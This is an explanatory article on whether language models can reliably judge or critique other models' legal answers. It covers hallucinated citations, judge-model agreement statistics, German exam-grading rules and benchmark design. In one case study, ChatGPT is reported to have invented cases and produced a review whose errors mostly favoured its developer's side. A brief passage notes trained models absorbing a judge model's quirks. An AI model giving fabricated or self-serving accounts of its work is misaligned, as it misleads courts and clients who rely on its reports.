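# Can one language model reliably critique or defend another's legal answer, and how should such disputes be judged?

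## Answers, critiques, defences and verdicts

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word or part of a word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, and lawyers, law students and people without a lawyer now ask them legal questions. Some users then ask a second model to check the first one's answer. The second model may find a real mistake, miss one, or object to something that was right, and the user has to work out which has happened. Law firms and courts now face the practical questions of whether one model can reliably criticise or defend another's legal work, and who should decide when the two conflict. These are also research questions for the people who build and test models.

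A chatbot's fluent answer can be false because the chatbot produces the combination of words that its model predicts to be most likely. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) warns court judges in England and Wales that this output "is not necessarily the most accurate answer". A plausible falsehood produced this way is called a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two causes. First, some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer them from other facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has just finished its first round of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Second, most tests of models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses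 scores higher than one that admits doubt. The page number of a court decision and the exact wording of one of its paragraphs look much like birthdays, in that a model cannot infer them from other facts.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court cases involving hallucinated material. It contained 2,334 cases in November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of that year to 376 in the third, a decline Charlotin credits largely to better models and tools.

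### A dispute over one clause

Suppose a small company wants to leave a supply contract. Clause 9 lets either party end it on 30 days' written notice. Clause 14 adds that notices "shall be sent by registered post". The company emailed its notice on 1 March and asks a model whether the contract ended on 31 March.

The model replies that it did, because an email counts as writing and 30 days from 1 March is 31 March. The *answer* is this reply, together with its reasoning and the clauses it cites.

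A second model reads the answer and raises two objections, which make up the *critique*. The first is that the email did not count as notice, because clause 14 requires registered post. The second is that the notice period is 60 days. This is a *false alarm*, an objection to something that was right, because clause 9 gives 30 days.

The first model, or a third one, may now write a *defence*, a reply that upholds the answer. Here the defence quotes clause 9 on the 30 days and argues that the email was good enough because the supplier replied to it and stopped deliveries. If the first model had instead withdrawn its claim about the email, rightly or wrongly, that would have been a *concession*.

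A *verdict* is a decision on whether the answer, or a single objection to it, is sound. Anyone who reads clause 9 can reject the objection about 60 days. Judging the objection about registered post requires legal knowledge, because it depends on whether a clause that names one method of delivery rules out all others and whether the supplier's conduct cured the defect. Competent lawyers might disagree, because some legal questions have no single right answer. A *defensible answer* is one that some competent lawyers could accept, even if others would decide differently.

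A *judge model* is a language model that gives the verdict. A *false endorsement* is the acceptance of a wrong answer, for example if a judge model accepted an answer that gave 10 March as the end of the contract. In *adjudication*, a human expert settles the dispute between answer and critique.

### Where one model reviews another

The most familiar setting is the second opinion. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025, a lawyer used ChatGPT to improve a brief and then ran the text through Claude, Gemini and Grok. Twenty-one fake quotations still reached the court, which imposed a $10,000 sanction, according to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*. The opening brief contained only 23 case quotations, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025). The case shows that three further models can fail to stop a gross and checkable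 error, but not how often they fail, because courts never hear about the briefs that a second model rescued.

Models also review other models' answers in benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. Legal answers are long and expert readers are expensive, so many benchmarks use a judge model to grade the answers. The judge model may compare each answer with a *reference answer*, an expert's model solution, or check it against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that an expert wrote before grading began. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, found that legal benchmarks have converged on expert rubrics since 2025. Benchmark grading usually involves only an answer and a verdict, with no critique or defence.

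Developers also use verdicts to train models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model writes answers, a judge model rates them, and training makes the higher-rated kind of answer more likely. Kalai and colleagues list this among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. But the trained model may pick up the judge model's quirks along with its sound judgments. Nagl describes an earlier experiment on Swiss law exams in which researchers tuned the instructions given to a model so that a strict judge model would grade its answers highly. Those instructions fitted the strict judge too closely, while instructions tuned to a lenient judge carried over better to other judges. The experiment changed only the instructions, not the model, so it bears on training only by analogy.

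The same mistake has different consequences in these settings. A single false endorsement can put a false quotation before a court. A benchmark averages over many answers, so scattered mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent bias does not. In training, the new model learns that bias.

### How lawyers build an answer

American law schools teach a four-step order called IRAC (issue, rule, application, conclusion). German students learn a similar form, the appraisal style, in which they state each question, set out the legal requirements, test the facts against them and reach a result.

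Columbia Law School's *Organizing a Legal Discussion* (2024) uses the example of a sculpture of a tree made from old shoes. The issue is whether an American statute on artists' rights protects it. The rule comes from the statute, which covers "works of visual art" but excludes advertising and promotional material, and from two court decisions. The statute does not define advertising or promotional material, so both decisions relied on dictionary definitions, and one treated even non-commercial promotion as excluded. The application compares the rule with what the sculpture does, which is to draw public attention to sustainability and encourage people to support it. The conclusion is that a court will likely find the sculpture outside the statute.

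The statute and the two decisions are the *authorities* here, the sources the legal claims rest on. A decision's *holding* is what the court decided on a point of law in order to resolve the case. A remark the court made in passing is not part of the holding, and a careless writer can easily cite one as the other.

Wayne, Painter and colleagues (2025) explain in *Which Court Is Binding?* that a court must follow the decisions of higher courts that cover its territory. Other decisions are merely persuasive, meaning they count only as far as their reasoning convinces. A federal trial court in North Carolina must follow the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit. It does not have to follow the Sixth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal trial courts in Ohio. Whether an answer "relies on a case that is not binding" can therefore depend on the court, and a model cannot settle that objection unless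 the court is identified.

Each step of a legal answer can fail in a different way, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches the common failures to the checks that catch them. A database lookup exposes a case that does not exist. Only a careful reading of the decision shows that a real case does not support the point. A citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision, flags one that has been overturned or set aside. No lookup catches a weak argument, such as one that concedes a point unnecessarily, so a lawyer who knows the client and the case has to find it. Hicks reports that in recent tests of AI-written briefs, even the strongest models sometimes made the errors that are harder to catch.

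In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review an answer. The lawyers typically split it into single assertions, check whether each is correct, ask whether each correct one is relevant, and then look for omissions. In one example, an answer about the payment terms of a service contract correctly gave two relevant points, the payment schedule and the 45 days allowed for invoices. It also included a true statement that the reviewer marked irrelevant, and it left out the supplier's right to suspend services when payment is late. Under the paper's proposed measures, this answer scores 100% for correctness, because nothing in it was false, and two-thirds for completeness, because it included two of the three relevant points. Two models that seem to disagree about such an answer may therefore both be right, if one is judging its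 correctness and the other its completeness.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers who want to know whether a judge model can replace a human usually let both rate the same answers and count how often they match. The raw count flatters the raters. Suppose two raters each accept or reject 100 legal answers, with this result:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A accepts** | 70 | 10 |
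| **Rater A rejects** | 10 | 10 |

The two raters match on 80 of the 100 answers, so raw agreement is 80%. But each rater accepts 80 answers. Two raters who accepted answers at random at that rate would both accept 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both reject 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% of the answers by chance.

*Kappa* measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

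kappa = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The same raw agreement can give quite different kappas. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare (2026)*, a review from outside law, cites a study with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 51% agreement. Kappa is often much lower than raw agreement. *Reliability without Validity (2026)* tested 21 judge models on general, non-legal tasks. On a well-known set of chatbot conversations, the model with the highest kappa matched the reference labels 85% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.51.

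The labels researchers give kappa values deserve little weight. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques (2026)* gives "fair" as the usual label for values from 0.2 to 0.4, which would cover the example above. *AppellateGen (2026)*, a benchmark of appeal judgments, calls a kappa of 0.452 "substantial", though the usual label would be "moderate".

When nearly every answer gets the same rating, chance agreement is so high that kappa can be low even for raters who mostly agree. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner? (2026)*, three people rated models' reasoning about European human rights cases. Most ratings were at the top of the scale, and chance-corrected agreement was between 0.09 and 0.14, although all three people ranked the tested set-ups in the same order. A low kappa is therefore a reason to check the table of ratings before concluding that the raters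 disagreed.

Grades on a scale need other measures. *Correlation* measures how closely two graders' grades rise and fall together, from 1 (perfectly in step) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (opposed). *Intraclass correlation* estimates the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from the graders.

Correlation does not measure whether grades are too high or too low overall. Nagl points out that it can be perfect even when every grade is three points too high, an error that leaves a ranking unchanged but can change who passes an exam. Correlation also becomes unstable when almost all answers are right. Enguehard and colleagues had this problem when more than 90% of answers were fully correct, because one changed rating could change the correlation sharply.

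### Agreement, accuracy and validity

*Agreement* means raters give the same judgement, and *accuracy* means their judgements are right. *Validity* means a score measures what it is meant to measure, which here is the legal quality of an answer. Two raters who rely on the same outdated textbook will agree and both be wrong. A program that checks whether cited cases exist may be almost perfectly accurate, but its score would not be a valid measure of legal quality, because a bad argument can cite real cases.

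A single agreement figure also doesn't show the direction of the errors. *Beyond Case Law (2026)* compared a judge model with human raters on answers to questions about statutes and regulations. They agreed on 88.3% of the answers. The judge model rejected an answer that the humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted one that they rejected in only 0.9%. It would suit someone worried about wrong answers being accepted fairly well, but a benchmark that relied on it would understate the tested model's accuracy, putting it at 62% when the human raters put it at 72%.

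A judge model's accuracy depends on the standard it is measured against, and in expert fields that standard is a choice. One judge model in the healthcare review matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%.

Validity is the hardest of these to establish, and agreement among judge models is only weak evidence of it. *Magis-Bench (2026)*, a benchmark built from Brazilian exams for future court judges, used four judge models, which ranked the tested models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.984 where 1 means identical rankings. The paper interprets this as a sign that the judge models respond to genuine differences in quality. They may well do so, but models can share errors, and Nagl records no comparison with human graders for this benchmark. The human rights study does have such a comparison. Its three judge models agreed with each other far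 more than its three human graders did, and *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* concludes that the models followed a pattern common to models rather than human judgment. Because human graders also disagree among themselves, Nagl treats even a judge model's agreement with them as evidence of validity but not proof.

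## Which legal claims have a right answer

Measuring whether a verdict is accurate requires knowing the right answer, but a legal answer usually mixes claims that have a right answer with claims that do not. A piece of legal advice may cite a case, quote it, explain what it stands for, apply it to a client's facts and take a position on a point that courts have not settled. A critic can object to any of these, but each objection would be settled in a different way.

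### Four kinds of claim

A *fact of record* is something that a document either contains or doesn't. Examples include whether a case exists, which court decided it, whether the decision includes a quoted sentence, and who signed a brief. Anyone with access to the official record can settle a dispute about these facts, with or without legal training. Finding a case proves that it exists, but failing to find it proves much less unless the search covered a complete database, because free websites omit many decisions.

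A *reading* is a claim about what a document means, for example that a decision supports the proposition a lawyer cites it for. To check that claim, someone has to read the decision and identify its holding. Most disputes over readings end when one side produces the passage, but a few continue because the passage is ambiguous.

An *application* is a claim that certain facts satisfy, or fail to satisfy, a rule that both sides accept. Some applications need only arithmetic, such as counting 30 days from 1 March, while others need judgement, such as deciding whether a sculpture made of old shoes counts as promotional material. Earlier decisions on similar facts narrow the range of acceptable results. Sometimes the two sides turn out to have assumed different facts. If competent lawyers still disagree after considering the earlier decisions and agreeing on the facts, only the court that hears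 the case can settle the dispute, and it does so for those parties.

*Contested doctrine* covers claims about what the rule is where courts disagree or have not yet ruled. Only a higher court or a legislature can settle such a point, and only for the territory it governs. An answer can still be wrong if it presents one side's position as settled law. The claim that a point is settled is a reading of the decisions, and a lawyer can check it against them.

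One sentence often contains several kinds of claim. "Under *Smith v. Jones*, an email is valid notice" asserts that the case exists, that it held something about email, and that the holding is still good law. A reviewer therefore must split the sentence, as the lawyers interviewed by Enguehard and colleagues did, before deciding what evidence each part needs.

### A dispute over 56 briefs

A November 2026 dispute between two models over *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* contains all four kinds. In that case, authors, newspapers and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal trial court in Manhattan. The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted works without permission is *fair use*, an exception in American copyright law. Courts weigh four statutory factors. The first is the purpose and character of the use, which favours "transformative"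 uses, those that serve a new purpose. The fourth is the effect on the market for the original work.

On 6 November the judge in the case, Sidney Stein, accepted 56 amicus briefs, which are written arguments from people and organisations outside the lawsuit. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists who filed them and for which side. Twenty-nine support the plaintiffs, 19 the defendants and 8 neither, according to *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Kang, 2026). Kang's organisation, Authors Alliance, filed one of the briefs supporting the defendants.

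*Claude checks ChatGPT's review of 56 amicus briefs* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), published in a personal newsletter on 12 November, contains Claude's critique of ChatGPT-6's assessment of the briefs. According to the critique, ChatGPT summarised the substance of only about 14 briefs, speculated about 13 more, left out 29 and added a 57th that nobody had filed. Claude also listed invented, misdescribed and missing cases, and concluded that most of the errors favoured OpenAI and Microsoft.

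A day later, Hetzscholdt (2026) published ChatGPT's concession in *ChatGPT: I failed to deliver reliable, comprehensive legal research*. It repeats the critique's tally of 26 classified errors, 17 favouring the defendants and two favouring the plaintiffs, and includes the statement that ChatGPT could not "independently certify every one of these criticisms from the audit alone". Such a concession proves little, since ChatGPT relied on the critique for its account of what had gone wrong.

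The critique is limited because Claude had not read all 56 briefs in full. Its descriptions of individual briefs rest partly on quotations in the tracker and on the filers' summaries. Both developers also have an interest in this area of law. OpenAI is a defendant in the case, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the defendant in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, an earlier lawsuit over training on books. Anthropic's interests conflict, because it competes with OpenAI but would also benefit from a broad fair-use rule. Claude faults ChatGPT in the critique for omitting a ruling that went against Anthropic.

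The newsletter's record of this exchange is a useful example because an outsider can check many of Claude's objections against court records and the tracker. But one exchange is not enough to tell how often ChatGPT invents cases or how often Claude's objections are sound.

### What the records settle

Several objections concern facts of record, and the documents confirm them. According to the critique, ChatGPT called *Harper & Row* the "Lotus magazine case", but the magazine was *The Nation*. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Harper & Row Publishers, Inc. v. Nation Enterprises*, a summary of the 1985 decision, explains that *The Nation* obtained Gerald Ford's unpublished memoirs and printed an article that copied at least 300 to 400 words from them verbatim. Justice O'Connor's opinion for the Supreme Court also names the magazine.

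ChatGPT had also placed *Bartz* and a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, in the Southern District of New York. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the rulings in both cases, as shown on the first pages of its *Order on Fair Use* (2025) in *Bartz* and its *Order Granting Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* in *Kadrey*. ChatGPT's answer was also wrong that American law has "no DMCA", because the court ruled on a claim under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in the *Kadrey* order.

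Naming the wrong district is a more serious error than naming the wrong magazine. Judge Stein sits in the Southern District of New York, which is part of the Second Circuit. His ruling will be the first there on whether training is fair use, according to Sag's *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. A reader who believed ChatGPT's answer would think that Judge Stein's colleagues had already decided the question twice.

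The tracker supports the objection about the 57th brief. Hendrix links NetChoice, a technology trade group, to the same court document as two other trade groups, so NetChoice signed a joint brief. It is a fact of record that Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation filed a brief in which they declare no side. Hendrix adds that their argument, that licences for AI training are workable, favours the plaintiffs. That is an interpretation, and two people could label the brief differently without either having misread the docket.

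The most serious allegation is that ChatGPT cited two cases that do not exist, "Hochstein v. Newsweek" and "Sony v. Dean Music". Neither appears in ordinary web searches, so the allegation is very likely right, but confirming it would require searching a full court database. The wording in Claude's critique, that the cases "appear not to exist", is suitably cautious.

Other objections are about how ChatGPT read the cases it cited. According to the critique, it cited two cases for propositions they do not support: *Hays v. Sony*, a decision about who owns work made for an employer, and *Allen v. Greenwood*, an English case about a landowner's right to light. Both cases exist, so looking up their names would not expose these errors.

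The *Bartz* order supports the critique's further objection that ChatGPT reversed the burden of proof. The Northern District of California held that Anthropic, as the party claiming fair use, had to prove it, and cited three Supreme Court decisions. Questions of doctrine can therefore also have a right answer when the courts with authority over them have given one.

### What the records leave open

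The objection about omitted precedents combines a factual claim, that ChatGPT's answer doesn't mention a case, with a legal judgement that the omission matters. The factual claim can be checked by reading the answer, but whether the omission matters depends on which court will decide the dispute.

One of the omitted cases is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which Claude's critique cites on whether lost licensing fees count as harm to a market. The Second Circuit decided it in 1994, so Judge Stein must follow its holding. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026) also cites the case, though it supports neither party and argues that training is highly transformative. An account of the litigation that leaves out *Texaco* is hard to defend when even a scholar sympathetic to the defendants' main argument cites it.

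*Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, also missing from ChatGPT's answer, comes from the Third Circuit, so it is persuasive, not binding, in New York, but it is still relevant to whether the law is settled. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *The Open Questions in US Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the trial court in *Ross* described its fair-use issues as "hard", with substantial grounds for disagreement, and the two California judges later reached a different conclusion about training generative models. An answer that treats training as transformative "per se", as the critique alleges ChatGPT's did, wrongly presents the law as settled when courts are divided.

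The hardest objection concerns the claim that data provenance, meaning how a developer obtained its training texts, is a legally "weak" argument for the plaintiffs. Claude's critique disputes this by citing *Bartz*, where the court ruled against Anthropic over its store of pirated books and the parties later settled for $1.5 billion. The critique describes the ruling accurately. The Northern District of California found that training on the books and scanning books Anthropic had bought were both fair use, but that Anthropic "had no entitlement to use pirated copies for its central library".

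Two days after that order, the judge in *Kadrey* took a different approach. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate sites, but the judge held that the downloading had to be considered in light of its purpose, which was to train a model, and was therefore transformative as well. The source of the books could still matter, for instance if Meta's downloads had helped the pirate sites make money, but the plaintiffs had offered no evidence of this. The rulings differ partly because Anthropic had kept pirated books even after deciding not to train on them, but the *Kadrey* judge also expressly disagreed with *Bartz* on the law. Sag's brief takes another position, that provenance belongs under the fourth factor and is not a separate use to be judged by itself.

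"Weak" is therefore one side's position on contested doctrine. Claude was right to object if ChatGPT presented it as settled, but Claude's replacement is also incomplete. The *Bartz* ruling does not bind Judge Stein, and another judge rejected part of its reasoning within the same week. The settlement is a contract between the parties and creates no rule of law, though a company estimating its financial risk would want to know about it. An accurate answer would have described the disagreement and said that no court above Judge Stein had resolved it.

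In its critique, Claude accepts ChatGPT's overall conclusion as "a defensible mainstream view". That conclusion is that training is probably transformative, while outputs and how the data was acquired raise separate questions. An answer can contain invented cases and still reach a conclusion that competent lawyers hold. They are a good reason to distrust the document, but they are not evidence that its conclusion is wrong.

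### Split decisions as a test

Appeals usually go to a panel of judges. When the judges disagree, the majority decides the case, and the others may publish a dissent. Split decisions can serve as a ready-made test set of hard questions, because a dissent shows that at least one experienced lawyer who read the whole file would have decided the other way. Unanimous decisions from the same court provide a comparison group.

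How often a model sides with the majority is a poor measure of its accuracy on split decisions. The majority's view becomes the law in that court's territory, but before the ruling both outcomes were open, and one different appointment to the panel might have reversed the result. A better test would check whether the model identifies the question as close, states the strongest argument on each side, and is more confident about unanimous cases than split ones. Split decisions also suit experiments on persuasion, since an advocate can argue for either side in good faith.

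The sorting is imperfect. A dissent may turn on a procedural point unrelated to the question put to the model, and judges on a unanimous panel may have kept their doubts to themselves. A published decision may also have been in the model's training text, in which case the model could recall the outcome without working it out.

### How German exam law treats a defensible answer

German law schools and examiners face the same problem whenever a student's solution differs from the model solution. German courts have developed rules for these cases, which Nagl sets out. Candidates can challenge a grade in court because state law exams control entry to a profession and so affect the constitutional freedom to choose an occupation.

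German law gives an exam candidate an *answer latitude* (*Antwortspielraum*). An examiner may not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons. A court reviewing the grade fully checks whether the examiner followed this rule. It defers far more to the examiner on whether an argument was persuasive or well organised, and intervenes there only for faults such as failing to read the whole script or applying unequal standards.

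Even where candidates are free to reach different conclusions, a defensible solution with thin reasoning may earn fewer points than a well-reasoned one. An examiner can accept that a conclusion is open to the candidate and still criticise the argument for it. An objection of the form "the answer is wrong" does not show whether the fault is in the conclusion or the argument.

German law also forbids examiners from counting the same error twice by penalising *follow-on errors* (*Folgefehler*). These are steps that are wrong, or open to criticism, only because of a decision the candidate took earlier. The examiner decides how much weight a follow-on error still carries.

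Suppose an answer about the supply contract in the opening example misreads clause 9 and gives the notice period as 60 days. It will then put the end of the contract at 30 April instead of 31 March, and it may advise the company to pay for deliveries in April. A second model could list the period, the date and the payment advice as three separate faults. All three objections are true, but they come from one mistake, because the date and the advice follow correctly from the misread period. Someone who judged the answer by counting objections would think it three times as bad as it is.

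The rule exists to treat exam candidates fairly, so it cannot be applied unchanged to legal practice. A client who pays for unnecessary deliveries loses the money whether or not an examiner would call the mistake a follow-on error. Someone reviewing the client's advice therefore has to correct every consequence of a mistake, although someone assessing the model's reliability should count it only once. A defensible answer may also be bad advice if most courts would reject it.

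Judge models may well fail on both rules, and nobody knows how often. No study in Nagl's survey of automatic graders for legal answers had tested a grader with defensible alternative solutions or with follow-on errors. A judge model that compares an answer with a single reference answer is at particular risk, because a different but defensible route will look like an error.

### A model and 31 court judges decide the same appeal

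Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, tested a model by repeating an experiment that Spamann and Klöhn had run with 31 American federal judges and later with 91 law students. The model, judges and students all decided an appeal based on a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in which a general had supplied an army that committed war crimes. The hard legal question was whether someone who aids a crime is guilty only if the help was "specifically directed" at the crime.

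The tribunal's appeals chamber had answered this question both ways, in 2004 and in 2014. The experimenters gave each participant only one of the two decisions as a precedent. They also varied the defendant. In one version he regretted the war and worked for reconciliation, and in the other he mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The precedent was legally relevant, but the defendant's character was not supposed to be.

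Posner and Saran used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now outdated, and ran it 25 times on each of the four versions. Because the trial judgment and precedents were too long for it, the model worked from summaries of them that it had produced itself. The following rates of upholding the conviction can be worked out from the differences between groups that the paper reports:

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Court judges | Students | GPT-4o |
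|---|---|---|---|---|
| conviction | sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| conviction | unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| acquittal | sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| acquittal | unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

The model upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent favoured conviction, and still did so in 76% when it favoured acquittal. The court judges moved in the opposite direction, upholding the conviction 65% of the time when the precedent favoured conviction and 86% when it favoured acquittal. The model therefore followed precedent more than the judges did, but it followed precedent less than the students. The judges' figures are uncertain because there were only 31 judges across four versions, with a handful in each. The paper suggests that this small sample may explain their odd response to precedent.

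The experiment does not show that the model was right and the court judges were wrong. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so a court judge who departed from it broke no rule. And a defendant's later remorse might arguably be evidence of his state of mind at the time, in which case it would not be wholly irrelevant.

Posner and Saran draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that the model was a worse judge than the professionals, because it decided much as the students did, unless students make better judges than professionals. They see value in a court's ability to depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. This argument assumes what it needs to prove. Court judges surely have better judgement than students in many respects, but it does not follow that they are better at ignoring a defendant's personality, which is what the experiment tested. They also concede that no objective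 standard exists for deciding whose decisions were better.

A bail study that the paper discusses had such a standard. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee. Researchers could observe who fled and compare predictions with those outcomes. They found that a statistical model could have reduced jailing by 41.9% with no rise in crime. No comparable event after an appeal would show whether "specific direction" was really part of the law.

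Any single verdict in the experiment was defensible, because the tribunal's own decisions supported both outcomes, but the pattern of the court judges' verdicts is harder to defend. If a defendant's character is legally irrelevant, it should not change the rate of upheld convictions from 40% to 100%. Some of those decisions presumably rested on a reason the law excludes, yet none of the written explanations mentions sympathy. A lawyer or model reading the opinions one at a time could not have found this fault, because it appears only when someone changes an irrelevant fact and compares the results.

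In the experiment, three court judges voted to overturn the conviction while giving reasons for upholding it, which is a mistake on any theory of law. The model never contradicted itself this way in 100 runs, although the judges had only an hour to read the file.

Later models gave mixed results. In 12 of Posner and Saran's 14 repetitions with different models and settings, the model decided more like the students than like the court judges. Some models that could read the full documents did respond to the defendant's character. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the newest they tested, did not respond to it, and its decisions were further from the court judges' than GPT-4o's were.

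### Different answers from the same model

The 25 runs on each version also show how much one model's answers vary. A language model chooses each word partly at random, and a setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. Posner and Saran set it to 0.7, a common middle value, because they wanted some variation. When the precedent favoured acquittal and the defendant was unsympathetic, the figures in the table correspond to 18 runs that upheld the conviction and 7 that overturned it. Of the 300 possible pairs of runs, 126 (18 × 7) contain one verdict of each kind, so two users who gave the model this same appeal would have received opposite answers 42% of the time.

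Small changes in the set-up can also affect a model's answers. GPT-4.1 responded to precedent in the expected direction at temperature 1.0 but in the reverse direction at 0.7. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to evaluate the trial court's decision as a legal scholar, instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, precedent had a stronger effect and the defendant's character began to matter. Nagl notes that models used to grade answers are also unstable, drifting between runs, and recommends grading each answer more than once with one fixed version of the model.

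When two models disagree, the second model's objection may reflect chance more than insight into the law if the first model would have reversed its own answer on a second attempt. A user can easily check this by asking the first model the same question several times in fresh conversations. If it names different courts for the same decision, at least one reply is false, and looking up the decision will show which. If it changes sides on contested doctrine, both replies may be defensible, and the mistake is presenting either as the only answer.

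Consistency does not guarantee a right answer either. GPT-4o was most consistent when the defendant was sympathetic and the precedent supported the conviction. It upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, but most of the court judges given that version voted to overturn it.

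## What makes a model a reliable judge of a legal answer

A judge model can be consistent and still be wrong, so researchers check its verdicts against those of human experts. The usual argument for letting a model take an expert's place runs as follows:

1. Experts' grades are a good standard for the quality of a legal answer.
2. The judge model matches those grades as well as another expert would.
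3. The match holds for the answers that people dispute.
4. The model can therefore stand in for an expert.

Most studies of legal answers examine how closely judge models agree with experts. Their results depend heavily on what researchers give the judge along with the answer.

### Four ways to set up a judge model

In the simplest set-up, the judge model gets the question, the answer and an instruction to grade it. *GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two older open models, Llama-3 and Mixtral, graded German students' solutions to a criminal-law case. The models saw a few examples but no sample solution or rubric, and their grades barely correlated with the human ones (0.06 at best). Newer models do better. Nagl reports that when GPT-5 graded 205 scripts from four American law-school exams with only a bare instruction, its grades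 correlated with the professors' at 0.66 to 0.80. Adding the professors' rubrics raised the correlation to between 0.78 and 0.93.

A *reference answer* makes judging easier, because the judge model can compare two texts instead of working out the law for itself. LEXam, a benchmark drawn from 340 Swiss law exams, uses this design and provides a reference answer for each of the 2,841 open-ended questions among its 7,537 (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026, *GPBAM*). *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 596 German exam cases, adds ten general criteria to the reference answer, such as whether a solution spots the issues and applies the rules to the facts. Nagl and colleagues checked their judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, on 45 solutions to 15 of the cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person working with it, and one by a model.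 Three blind reviewers graded every solution.

A third option is a *rubric* written for the individual question. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses such rubrics for 413 questions on American law. Practising attorneys spent about four hours on each question, and the average rubric has nine yes-or-no criteria. In one question, a Virginia haulage company wants to stop paying the firm that leased it two refrigerated trailers, which no longer keep cold and whose manufacturer is bankrupt. An answer passes only if it meets all 12 criteria for that question and its cited sources check out. Claude Opus 4.8 failed because it missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but failed because it cited no authority. Across the benchmark, 4.3% of attempts met every criterion and failed only because a link was invalid or did not lead to the authority claimed, so a judge model that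 looked only at the rubric would have passed them.

The fourth design needs neither a reference answer nor a rubric. Enguehard and colleagues built a program called LeMAJ, in which a model splits the answer into single points and checks each against the contract, as the lawyers they interviewed do.

### What guidance adds

Al Zubaer and colleagues gave 27 models different amounts of guidance to measure its effect. The models graded students' solutions to two cases on Germany's scale from 0 to 18. The 71 solutions to the criminal-law case were take-home work, while students wrote the 16 solutions to the public-law case in five hours under exam conditions. The study measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of kappa for grades on a scale. It weights each gap between grades by its square, so a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one.

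Nagl reports that the best kappa rose from 0.58 to 0.91 in public law and from 0.31 to 0.60 in criminal law when models had both a sample solution and a rubric rather than neither. For GPT-5, the rubric helped more than the sample solution, and the two together helped most. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so a developer cannot assume that guidance that helps one model will help its successor.

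The public-law figure of 0.91 equals the agreement between the instructor and assistants who used the rubric. It is probably an overestimate, though, because it is the best result from about a hundred combinations of model and instructions, all tested on the same 16 scripts. The lower figure in criminal law may not be due to the subject, because those solutions were more than four times as long, and the rubric came from a legal expert who did not set the case and may have weighted it differently than the instructor would have.

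Al Zubaer and colleagues also pooled the grades of several models. This raised kappa by up to 0.15 over the best single model in the pool, and the gain was largest when the models had both the sample solution and the rubric. Pooling works when one model's error offsets another's, so it cannot remove an error they all share.

Enguehard and colleagues tested whether splitting an answer helps by comparing LeMAJ with an off-the-shelf judge that scores the answer as a whole. Both ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions about the company's own collection of contracts, LeMAJ's correctness scores correlated with the lawyers' at 0.26, against 0.08 for the off-the-shelf judge. On 170 answers about public contracts, the correlations were 0.70 for LeMAJ and 0.02 for the off-the-shelf judge.

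The difference is large, but the test was narrow. The models rarely gave wrong answers about the public contracts, so the researchers wrote 20 wrong or partly wrong ones. Errors written for a test may be easier to find than those a model makes on its own. LeMAJ's scores also matched the lawyers' to the nearest quarter point on 95% and 88% of the answers, but a program that called every answer fully correct would have done about as well, because roughly nine in ten were. The researchers work for Amazon Web Services and Robin AI, a legal technology company, and they present LeMAJ partly as a commercial tool.

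Splitting answers into single points also helped people agree on correctness. Two lawyers gave the same correctness rating 77% of the time when they rated whole answers and 88% of the time when they rated single points. Their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. A lawyer can usually check a point by reading the contract, but whether the point matters depends on what the client needs.

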